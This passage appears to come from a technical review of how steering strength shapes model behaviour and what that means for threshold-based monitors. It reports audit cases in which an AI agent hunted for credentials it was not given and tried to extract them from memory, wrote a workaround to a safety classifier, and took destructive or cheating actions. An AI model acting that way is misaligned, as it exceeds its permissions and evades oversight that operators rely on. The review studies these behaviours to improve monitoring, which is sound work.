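In 68 of the 70 pairs, the rating rose with steering strength, and the fitted line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90). The slope depended on training. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the instruction-trained version, whereas instruction training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

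These results probably overstate how linearly behaviour changes with steering strength in general. Yu and colleagues picked the layer for each model partly by how well the ratings followed the steering strength, which favours linear results. An R² of 0.90 is also compatible with a curve. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2.8 at five evenly spaced strengths have an R² of 0.91, even though the score drops at the highest strength. An average over answer probabilities also changes smoothly even when the model's most likely answer changes suddenly.

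Jeong steered nine models, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, along emotion directions. The steering strength ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 of the residual stream's length, but Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the total push was larger than the amount added at any one layer. Jeong reports that responses rose steadily with strength. Part of this rise is automatic, because one measure was the projection onto the emotion direction, which steering directly increases.

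A separate emotion classifier, which provides better evidence, found the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons between steered and unsteered text. In GPT-2, the change was abrupt when Jeong steered the continuation of an aggressive prompt towards calm. The classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 to 0.041 at 0.02, which Jeong calls the flip point. The model wrote one greedy continuation at each strength, so this result shows where the switch occurs for only one prompt. Across many prompts, the share of continuations that switch could rise more gradually with strength.

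The usable range above the flip point differed greatly between model families. Raising the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 multiplied the perplexity of GPT-2's text by 1.7 and that of text from the base version of Llama 3.2 3B by 125. Jeong suggests starting at 0.005 with any model.

### Responses that rise and fall

The theorems on steering allow a behaviour to peak and then decline as steering strength increases, when that behaviour is only one of several ways to express a concept. A decline has been reported in three sweeps of steering strength.

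Yap studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap trained probes for five traits of software agents and turned each probe into a steering direction. The model attempted 50 tasks in each of 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap counted every tool call except a question to the user as proactive.

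The table shows the average number of proactive calls per run when Yap steered all tokens, and the share of runs with no tool calls at all, which Yap used as a sign of collapse.

| Steering strength α | Autonomy: calls | Autonomy: runs without any | Tool use: calls | Tool use: runs without any | Deference: calls | Deference: runs without any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
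| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% | 0.44 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% | 1.22 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Yap describes three patterns. Steering for autonomy or deference produced an inverted U, in which proactive calls increased and then dropped to zero as steering got stronger. Steering for persistence or for risk calibration (a willingness to take bold approaches) only suppressed behaviour, and the model asked the user fewer questions without doing more by itself. Yap calls the pattern for tool use a phase transition. At α = 2, more runs than usual contained no tool call, but at α = 3 most runs contained at least one, and 88% of all calls were web searches.

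The average number of proactive tool calls rises with each increase in steering strength. Yap plots the effect size, which is the change in the average divided by the spread between runs. This peaks at 0.63 for α = 2, then falls to 0.39 for α = 3 because the number of searches varied enormously from run to run, not because the model searched less.

Probe accuracy did not predict how a direction would affect behaviour. The probe for risk calibration had an R² of 0.795 and its direction only suppressed behaviour, while the probes for tool use (0.792) and deference (0.737) gave directions that made the model more active. Vector length, SAE type and layer did not predict the effect either.

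Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including pirate talk, neuroticism, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. They steered layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score typically peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined. Misaligned behaviours and personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner than personas and writing styles, while a few formatting habits kept improving with stronger steering.

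The best coefficient also depended on how much data was used to build the direction. For a vegan persona, it was higher when the direction was built from more examples. Bas and Novak's explanation is that more data removes noise from the direction, so the model can be steered more strongly. But they found that the difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added data. Unless they rescaled the vectors to a common length, the same coefficient produced a smaller change for the larger datasets, which would account for some of the increase in the best coefficient.

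In the third study, the behaviour that peaked was a reaction against the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards SAE features unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked the model to explain probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. No such restart occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

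One experiment tested ten steering strengths, centred on the level at which the model's first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. Restarts peaked at 2.7% of responses and successful corrections at 1.0%, both at strengths slightly below that level. With about 226 responses at each strength, those peaks represent roughly six restarts and two successful corrections, too few to establish how the rates vary with strength. A larger experiment, which calibrated the strength separately for each feature, found restarts in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and successful corrections in 3.8%.

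Another experiment by McKenzie and colleagues suggests a reason for the peak. They gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, and it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, nearly always successfully. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Steering produces the off-topic text that needs correcting, but it also makes the model less likely to correct it. If the increase in off-topic text matters more at low strengths and the reduced ability to correct it matters more at high strengths, corrections will rise and then fall as steering gets stronger.

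### What an average curve hides

These curves average over many prompts, but a monitor has to classify one transcript at a time. Steering often moves the average answer in the intended direction while moving some individual answers the opposite way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the difference between the two examples in each pair used to build the direction was similar across pairs. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

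An average can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose that steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 60% on 70 prompts and lowers it from 50% to 20% on another 30. The average rises from 29% to 48%, and a plot of it would not show the drop on those 30 prompts. If they are the agentic tasks that an operator cares about, the plot would mislead the operator about whether steering makes the behaviour more or less common on those tasks.

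Averaging across prompts can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose four equal groups of prompts switch from never showing a behaviour to always showing it, one at each of the strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average then rises evenly from 25% to 100%. Each prompt still switches abruptly, so a small increase in the feature can make the behaviour appear in one transcript and leave another unchanged.

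An aggregate score can also hide which outputs changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, which the aggregate scores did not reveal.

### Coherence collapse as an explanation for the falls

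The main objection to the curves with peaks is that the rate of the behaviour falls after the peak only because more outputs become incoherent. Researchers can test this by calculating the rate among coherent outputs alone. Suppose that at a strength of 3, 90 of 100 outputs are coherent and 45 of those show the behaviour, while at a strength of 5, 40 are coherent and 20 of those show it. The overall rate falls from 45% to 20%, but the rate among coherent outputs is 50% at both strengths, so incoherence accounts for the whole fall. This calculation can still mislead, because the outputs that stay coherent may be the ones that steering affected least.

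We can run a rough version of this test on Yap's figures. For autonomy, proactive calls fell from 2.10 per run at α = 2 to 1.92 at α = 3. Among runs with at least one tool call, the average is 3.0 at both strengths. The fall therefore comes entirely from an increase in runs without calls, and by α = 5 no run has any. Deference also drops to zero at the strength where no run contains a tool call. Neither curve shows the model becoming less autonomous while it still works normally.

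The dip in tool use is harder to dismiss as a breakdown, because the share of runs with a tool call recovered from 42% at α = 2 to 74% at α = 3, and a model that had broken down would not recover under stronger steering. Yap attributes the dip to unstable formatting, so the model may have attempted tool calls at α = 2 but written them incorrectly, which would be a partial, reversible collapse.

The size of the push, α times the vector's length, does not determine when a model collapses. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.58, so α = 5 is a push of about 53, and it ended all tool use. The tool-use vector has a length of 23.84, so α = 3 is a push of about 72, applied one layer earlier, and 74% of runs still contained tool calls. A random-direction control would help separate the effect of the concept from general damage, but Yap does not report one, and neither do Jeong or Bas and Novak.

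Bas and Novak's results don't rule out collapse either. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased, even while the trait score was still rising. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across all their steered answers, compared with about 88 for prompting. A trait has less chance to show in an answer that no longer addresses the question, so the decline in the trait score could be a side effect of collapse.

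McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the output became repetitive at higher strengths and that this reduced recoveries. Their experiment with off-topic openings suggests that steering also weakens self-correction for another reason, but it doesn't measure how recoveries decline as strength increases over that range.

Yu et al. and Anthropic both tested general knowledge and found usable ranges of steering strength, but within those ranges most of the curves they describe only rise or only fall. So none of these open-model experiments confirms a reversal while output stays coherent, like the one Anthropic later reported in Claude Mythos Preview.

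### Steered and natural activations

Even when the output stays coherent, the interventional curve may turn down only at strengths outside the natural range. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of at most 8 on ordinary text, and a neuron in a later layer switches on above 10 and promotes refusals. Steering the feature to 12 then makes the model refuse and the curve turn down, but this happens at strengths that never occur in the text the monitor reads.

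Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution, including shifts along a difference of means and even replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it. They point out that this is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't, like the neuron in the example.

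*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost never exactly matches the activation from any prompt. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost always gives a point outside that set. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three open models and found none. The theorem applies equally to steering strengths of one millionth and one million, so it doesn't show whether a steered activation is close enough to a natural one for the model to respond to both in the same way.

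Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether interventions produce their effects through unnatural pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, the distance between the altered activation and its nearest natural neighbours poorly predicted whether an intervention relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other interventions did.

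Their own test instead holds each neuron in the later layers within the range that occurs in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The test identified the planted pathways well when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00). It was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural (AUROC 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models).

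Liu and Chen then applied the test to the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on one task, choosing between singular and plural verbs. For that method, the researchers first exclude the directions that carry the genuine signal, then search for another direction that produces the desired answer. This makes it more likely than ordinary steering to find an unnatural route. The results are reassuring about simple interventions at moderate strength, but the tasks required only a one-word choice, and the test can miss unnatural combinations.

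The strengths in several sweeps were probably well outside the natural range. Bas and Novak's directions are differences of means. If they did not rescale these directions, a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one, and a coefficient of 20 moves it twenty times as far. If Anthropic's steering factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, any factor above 1 exceeds the natural range. That would include most of the positive factors that left general knowledge intact.

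Yap reports that the tool-use steering vector at α = 3 is 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream. If that term means the typical size of a single entry, the vector is about 28% of the length of an activation with 2,048 entries. If it means the full length of the activation, the vector makes up nearly all of the resulting activation.

Steering at a natural strength can still produce an unnatural pattern of activation across a text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a form of steering whose strength varies from token to token. Most sweeps instead add the same vector at every token. Without steering, a danger feature might be strong on five tokens of a long transcript and weak on the rest. Steering could make it that strong on every token. A monitor that takes the maximum over the transcript would give both transcripts the same score, though the model might behave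 differently in each.

One result involves no steering, so it avoids both collapse and unnatural activations. To compare steering with prompting, Durmus gave Claude 3 Sonnet instructions that expressed different views on abortion and counted its anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions. The share was 46.5% with an instruction to have mixed feelings, rose to 83% with an instruction to oppose abortion generally, and fell to 68% with the strongest instruction, to oppose it in all circumstances. Each level had only one instruction, so the wording may explain the difference. The appendix gives no feature strengths for these prompts. Recording them would show whether the feature was also strongest under the strongest instruction. If it was, the result would be a fall in the observed curve.

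## An audit of Claude Mythos Preview in which amplifying a feature suppressed the behaviour

Unlike the sweeps on open models, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview includes one plotted case in which stronger steering suppressed a behaviour by making the model refuse to continue, while its output stayed coherent. In the audit, Anthropic investigated why earlier versions sometimes took reckless actions while working as a software agent. Anthropic believes these actions were significantly rarer and less severe in the final version.

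### The search for credentials

In the transcript behind the plotted case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the signing credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

Without steering, an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the transcript and peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive step, reading the program's memory. A threshold monitor relies on peaks like this. But Anthropic doesn't compare the peak with the feature's strength on harmless programming work, so we can't tell whether a strict threshold would have caught the proposal.

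Another feature, for persisting after failure, fired after each error, and one that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the search made progress. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, the model could stop in one transcript and continue in another with the danger feature equally strong in both, depending on how strong that drive was.

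The features showed that the model represented the search as risky, but gave no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. In a second transcript, a safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, yet a tool that translates activations into words described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's circumvention of a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

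### Steering in both directions

Anthropic steered the model along the "unsafe and risky code" direction at several positive and negative strengths and sampled continuations of the credential transcript. A judge model classified each continuation by whether the search for credentials continued.

For this transcript, the search was most common near zero steering, and steering in either direction made it less common. With negative steering, the model did not consider looking in protected places and pursued the task by ordinary means. With moderate positive steering, it often flagged the task as unsafe and declined to proceed.

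The refusals are good evidence against coherence collapse, since a model that explains why a task is unsafe is still writing coherently. Anthropic also reports that the suppression began at strengths well below those that degraded the output. It describes no random-direction control for this sweep. Steering in a random direction would be unlikely to make the model refuse on safety grounds, so the missing control matters more for negative steering, where the model did something else.

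The choice of transcript probably exaggerates the fall on both sides. Anthropic was studying this transcript because the model had misbehaved in it, and if the behaviour is already common without steering, changing the activations has more room to reduce it than to increase it. In some other settings, moderate positive steering did make the misaligned action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. This is the full rise and fall seen in the three-option softmax example, but Anthropic doesn't show the curves for these settings or say how many there were. The confidence intervals on the published curve cover repeated runs from one transcript, so they don't measure how much the curve would differ on another.

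Anthropic also gives no conversion from steering strength to the strengths the feature reaches in ordinary use. Suppose the average length of the residual stream is 100 and the feature never exceeds 8 on ordinary text. A steering strength of 0.05 would add 5 to the feature, and 0.2 would add 20. If refusals begin to dominate at 0.05, some ordinary transcripts could reach the same feature strength without steering, and a high threshold would flag many transcripts in which the model had refused. If they begin to dominate at 0.2, no ordinary transcript would reach that strength, and the fall in the behaviour would not affect a monitor.

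Negative steering has a similar problem. An SAE feature has a strength of zero when it is absent and can't go lower, so strong negative steering may do more than remove it. With that reservation, the result suggests that the model would seldom have searched for credentials in this transcript with the feature switched off, which is mildly encouraging for using a monitor with a low threshold.

### The dual-role explanation

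Anthropic proposes that features for transgressive actions encode both the content of the act and a negative connotation. At low strengths, amplifying such a feature makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. At high strengths, the negative connotation engages "a guilt/refusal circuit" that competes with the action and eventually overrides it.

The evidence for the connotation comes from comparing the feature with emotion vectors, which are directions associated with emotions. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all stand for negative emotions with high arousal. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

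A similarity of 0.13 is small but probably not a coincidence, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that two random directions in the open model OLMo-3 7B had a typical similarity of 0.012. When the random directions followed the actual spread of the model's activations, 95% of similarities were below 0.070. Chance levels may differ in Claude Mythos Preview, and picking the highest values from a larger set of emotions raises the similarity expected by chance. Even if the overlap is real, pushing the activation 10 units along the feature moves it only 1.3 units along "disgusted".

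Ten matches out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because the directions for hatred, disgust and rage probably resemble one another, and a feature similar to one will tend to be similar to the rest. People also usually write about risky code in warnings and complaints, so a feature for that topic could resemble the directions for negative emotions whether or not its emotional part causes refusals.

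To test whether the connotation causes the refusals, researchers could remove the emotional component from the feature's direction and steer with the remainder. If the connotation is the cause, refusals should become rarer. Anthropic reports no such test. The curve isn't enough to decide the question, because a peak can occur without any special circuit that switches on at high strength, as in the softmax example.

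There is a simpler possible explanation. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous code, and strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature may make the model mistake a routine task for such a request and refuse it. This explanation requires the model to have learned to refuse when it recognizes harm, but doesn't require it to feel guilt or disgust.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

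Many chat models have a refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that adding this direction to the activations made models refuse 100 harmless instructions. If the "unsafe and risky code" feature overlaps with a refusal direction, amplifying it would cause refusals directly, even if later layers did not recognize any danger. Anthropic reports the feature's similarity to emotions but not to a refusal direction, which would have been a more direct check.

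Studies of other models suggest the overlap could be slight. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness at the final token of the user's instruction and refusal downstream of it. Refusal rates alone therefore can't show whether a model's behaviour changed because it recognized less harm or because it responded to harm differently.

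*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal came later. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its similarity to the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. The model detected harm in every language tested but refused more reliably in some than in others.

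When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect disappeared before reaching the output. This is a problem for the plainer explanation, because it shows that a stronger harm signal does not automatically produce a refusal. The effect may depend on the model, the layer and the exact concept. A feature for unsafe code in an agent's own work need not behave like a direction for harmful requests.

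Reblitz-Richardson tested which information OLMo-3 uses to decide whether to refuse a request. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activation from one request to its partner. It first copied a single harm direction, then included other moral content as well. As more was copied, the model's moral judgements changed more, but refusal changed no more than it had with the harm direction alone. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral directions.

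In OLMo-3, a harm signal is a minor contributor to refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal responded to broader moral content. The sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero and left its moral judgements almost unchanged. A harm feature's activation could therefore stay the same after a modification that stops the model from refusing. If refusals are why a bad action becomes more common and then rarer as the feature gets stronger, that modification could make the action keep becoming more common.

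These studies support part of the dual-role explanation, that a model can represent an action as harmful and still carry it out because refusing is a further step. They don't test whether a negative emotional connotation links representing an action as harmful to refusing it.

### Calm before destructive actions

Anthropic's second surprising result concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not mentioned or changing a live database in response to a question. The researchers found examples in internal coding sessions, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and sampled new continuations while steering the model with emotion vectors, SAE features or persona vectors (directions for character traits).

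Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia reduced them, as did steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" personas.

Anthropic attributes these effects to changes in how often the model deliberates. The model can reason in a thinking block before it acts, which generally made destructive actions less likely. The calm vectors made thinking blocks rarer, while the negative emotion and careful persona vectors made them more common. Suppose the model acts destructively in 5% of cases when it deliberates and 30% when it doesn't. If calm steering cuts deliberation from 60% of cases to 20%, the overall rate of destructive actions rises from 15% to 25%, even though the 5% and 30% rates haven't changed.

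This explanation fits the results, but the steering changed other things besides deliberation. Forcing the model to deliberate under calm steering would show whether the increase disappears. Anthropic suspects a parallel with people, in whom negative moods can bring rumination and a reduced sense of agency, but this is more speculative than the finding about deliberation.

The emotion results offer some indirect support for the dual-role explanation, since they show that negative emotion vectors can suppress bad actions. But the emotion vectors suppressed them by leading the model to think more before acting, while the "unsafe and risky code" feature led it to refuse.

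Anthropic found the same pattern in unsteered transcripts. On average, the turns before a destructive action had stronger positive-emotion vectors, and weaker negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors, than the turns in the comparison group. An operator who expected frustration to precede destructive actions would therefore have monitored for the opposite of this pattern. The agreement between the steered and unsteered results is evidence that the steering effects were not just a product of unnatural activations.

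The comparison group consisted of turns before the model started a harmless thinking block in otherwise similar transcripts, so the difference could reflect whether the model was about to deliberate rather than whether it was about to do damage. Coding agents take many harmless actions without deliberating, and a calmness monitor might flag those too. Anthropic compares average activations, so the results don't give true or false positive rates at any threshold.

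Anthropic doesn't give a response curve either. For each type of vector, it plots the difference between positive and negative steering. This shows which direction makes destructive actions more common overall, but it would hide a peak in between. If the "unsafe and risky code" sweep had been summarized this way, two roughly equal falls on either side of zero would have looked like no effect.

### Changes during post-training

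Post-training is the set of later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. To see how it affected misaligned actions, Anthropic took transcripts in which post-trained models had misbehaved, cut them just before the action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The cut transcripts came from models that went on to misbehave, so they may already have contained subtle signs of misalignment for the pretrained model to continue.

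Anthropic had trouble tracing these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, and it did not clearly correlate with the change in how active the feature was. If features had fixed effects, an increase in cheating should go with more activity in the features that promote cheating. Searching the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour was sometimes more informative, turning up examples in which training had rewarded very similar actions.

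Anthropic doesn't say how many features changed or whether any switched from promoting a behaviour to suppressing it. Even so, an operator can't assume that a response curve from one version of a model applies to the next. Training that makes refusals more likely could move the peak to a lower feature strength, as a change of prompt does in the softmax example.

Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3 suggests one way this could happen. The refusal direction in the finished model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. That similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the model was not gradually approaching its final refusal direction. The directions for moral content, by contrast, had almost settled by the end of pretraining. A feature for unsafe code could likewise exist before post-training and become linked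 to refusal only during post-training.

The first stage of post-training also rotated OLMo-3's moral directions by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed fixed. A monitor that kept using a direction from before such a rotation would measure a feature with a strength of 6 as about 4.5, other things being equal. With a threshold of 5, it would miss the feature even if the response curve had not changed.

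### Later system cards

The white-box sections (the analyses of model internals) in Anthropic's system cards from June, July and September 2026 don't repeat the dual-role experiment on a newer model. The steering reported in later cards is mainly away from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Anthropic had already steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview this way, at a strength of 0.1 times the average activation length, which was roughly the most it could use before the output became abnormal. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and random control vectors had smaller or non-significant effects.

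The same strength measurably degraded the output of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (May 2026) reported that control vectors built from sentences about trains and similar subjects also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less than the evaluation-awareness vectors. One control vector degraded the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of the plot of output quality.

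For Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the researchers cut the steering strength to 0.01. Only one of the three evaluation-awareness vectors then had a clear effect on both misaligned behaviour and talk of being tested, and some controls changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. Steering in an arbitrary direction can apparently change how often a model misbehaves, so the "unsafe and risky code" sweep would be more convincing with similar controls.

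In the most strongly affected transcripts of both later experiments, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but ignored it in its final response. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may contribute more to acting on concerns than to noticing them. This resembles the separation between harm and refusal in open models, and is a reason not to treat a strong sign of concern as evidence that the model will hold back.

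The June card also describes steering against grader awareness, the model's representation of being graded during training. This reduced habits such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls. Anthropic notes that a more direct test of whether grader awareness encourages misalignment would be to steer towards it and look for more exploitative behaviour. A threshold monitor also depends on what happens as a feature's activation increases.

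The July and September cards rely on reading activations in unsteered transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates an activation into a short, sometimes inaccurate description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists cases in which the model represented an action as destructive or out of scope while taking it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "awareness of wrongdoing", in which the model does something it represents as wrong and describes it as routine.

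Such cases show that awareness of wrongdoing does not reliably stop these models in ordinary operation. They don't show how often it does stop them, because the researchers searched mainly transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, largely from early versions of the models. A transcript in which the same awareness led the model to refuse would be much less likely to be flagged. To draw the observed curve for a feature like "unsafe and risky code", researchers would need an unselected sample of agentic transcripts, with the feature's strength recorded for refusals as well as bad actions.

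## Experiments on why responses stay flat, jump or reverse

Anthropic's sweep on Claude Mythos Preview shows how steering strength affected the model's behaviour, but not what happened in the layers between the steering and the output. Researchers have traced this process in smaller open models and found that later layers often change little in response to a small change in an activation, but change abruptly in response to a slightly larger one. In Gemma 3 27B, they also found features that grow steadily with steering strength and suppress other features, which are strongest when there is no steering.

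### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved an activation from one natural value to another. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, the last token has activation A in the first prompt and B in the second. They reran the first prompt with A replaced by A + t(B − A), for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value.

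In Qwen2 0.5B, this distance barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. If the later layers were linear, it would have grown in proportion to t. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and later papers call them activation plateaus. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly, probably because both activations were in the same stable region.

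Earlier work on GPT-2 had found similar jumps. Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and showed that models acquire these jumps in training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

A monitor's score has no such jump, because the projection onto a direction changes linearly with t. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 at A and 10 at B, and the output jumps as t goes from 0.50 to 0.55. The score rises only from 6.0 to 6.4. A monitor with a threshold of 9 would raise no alarm at scores between 6.4 and 9, even though the output is already close to the output at B.

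Whether this matters in practice depends on how often the intermediate strengths occur. A and B come from real prompts, but the activations between them are artificial. If ordinary activations cluster near 2 and near 10, any threshold between the clusters works equally well. The experiment also measures the overall change in the output, not the rate of a behaviour such as writing unsafe code.

### The part of each layer that produces the plateaus

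Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) tested which type of block causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large by repeating the interpolation with one type's output held constant at its average. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely.

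The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalization, so they need a different explanation from the flattening at extreme steering strengths, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived from normalization. That flattening happens when the steering vector overwhelms the rest of the activation, whereas a plateau surrounds the activation the model originally computed.

The jump builds up over successive layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activations at every layer after the interpolation and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The same change can therefore shift a monitor's score gradually in an early layer and abruptly in a late one. A late-layer monitor's score would probably follow the output more closely, but there would be less time to intervene before the model produces the token.

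### Directions that break a plateau sooner

Models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so their feature directions must overlap slightly. Each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A model that computes with such features would need to suppress this noise while still responding to real features, a process called error correction. Its later layers should therefore respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

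Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction and kept its length constant, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector, which usually changes the length as well as the direction. If an activation has a length of 100, rotating it by 30 degrees leaves a component of about 87 along its original direction and adds a component of 50 along the new one.

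In their main experiment, the researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short text fragments. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change passes a set level. Directions for wealth and gender, which the researchers built from differences of means, had smaller plateau-breaking angles than random directions. But at some angles, a random direction changed the output at least as much as these directions did on up to about a third of the fragments.

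The researchers then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions and summarized the results with an exponent p. If p is 2, the response depends only on the size of the change, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction. If p is higher, the model responds more to the pure directions than to their mixtures. Suppose two directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees. An even mixture would also break it at 30 degrees if p is 2, but would need 45 degrees if each direction had a completely independent threshold.

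| Type of direction | Average p |
|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

Directions that stand for concepts had a higher p than the controls, and the result for differences of means held in six models. It also held at other layers and with other measures of the output. But the effect is small. With a p of 2.42, the even mixture in the example breaks the plateau at about 32 degrees instead of 30.

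Imprecise directions could be hiding a larger effect. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4 for those features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the plateaus might come from some general robustness the model learned rather than from error correction. In their preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

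Differences in sensitivity between directions may matter more than p to an operator who monitors several features. On one measure of the change in the model's predictions, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least. A single threshold for every feature could therefore flag one feature long after it had changed the output and another long before it did. Operators can't set better thresholds from this experiment, because it used arbitrary web text and did not measure any particular behaviour.

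### Basins around natural activations

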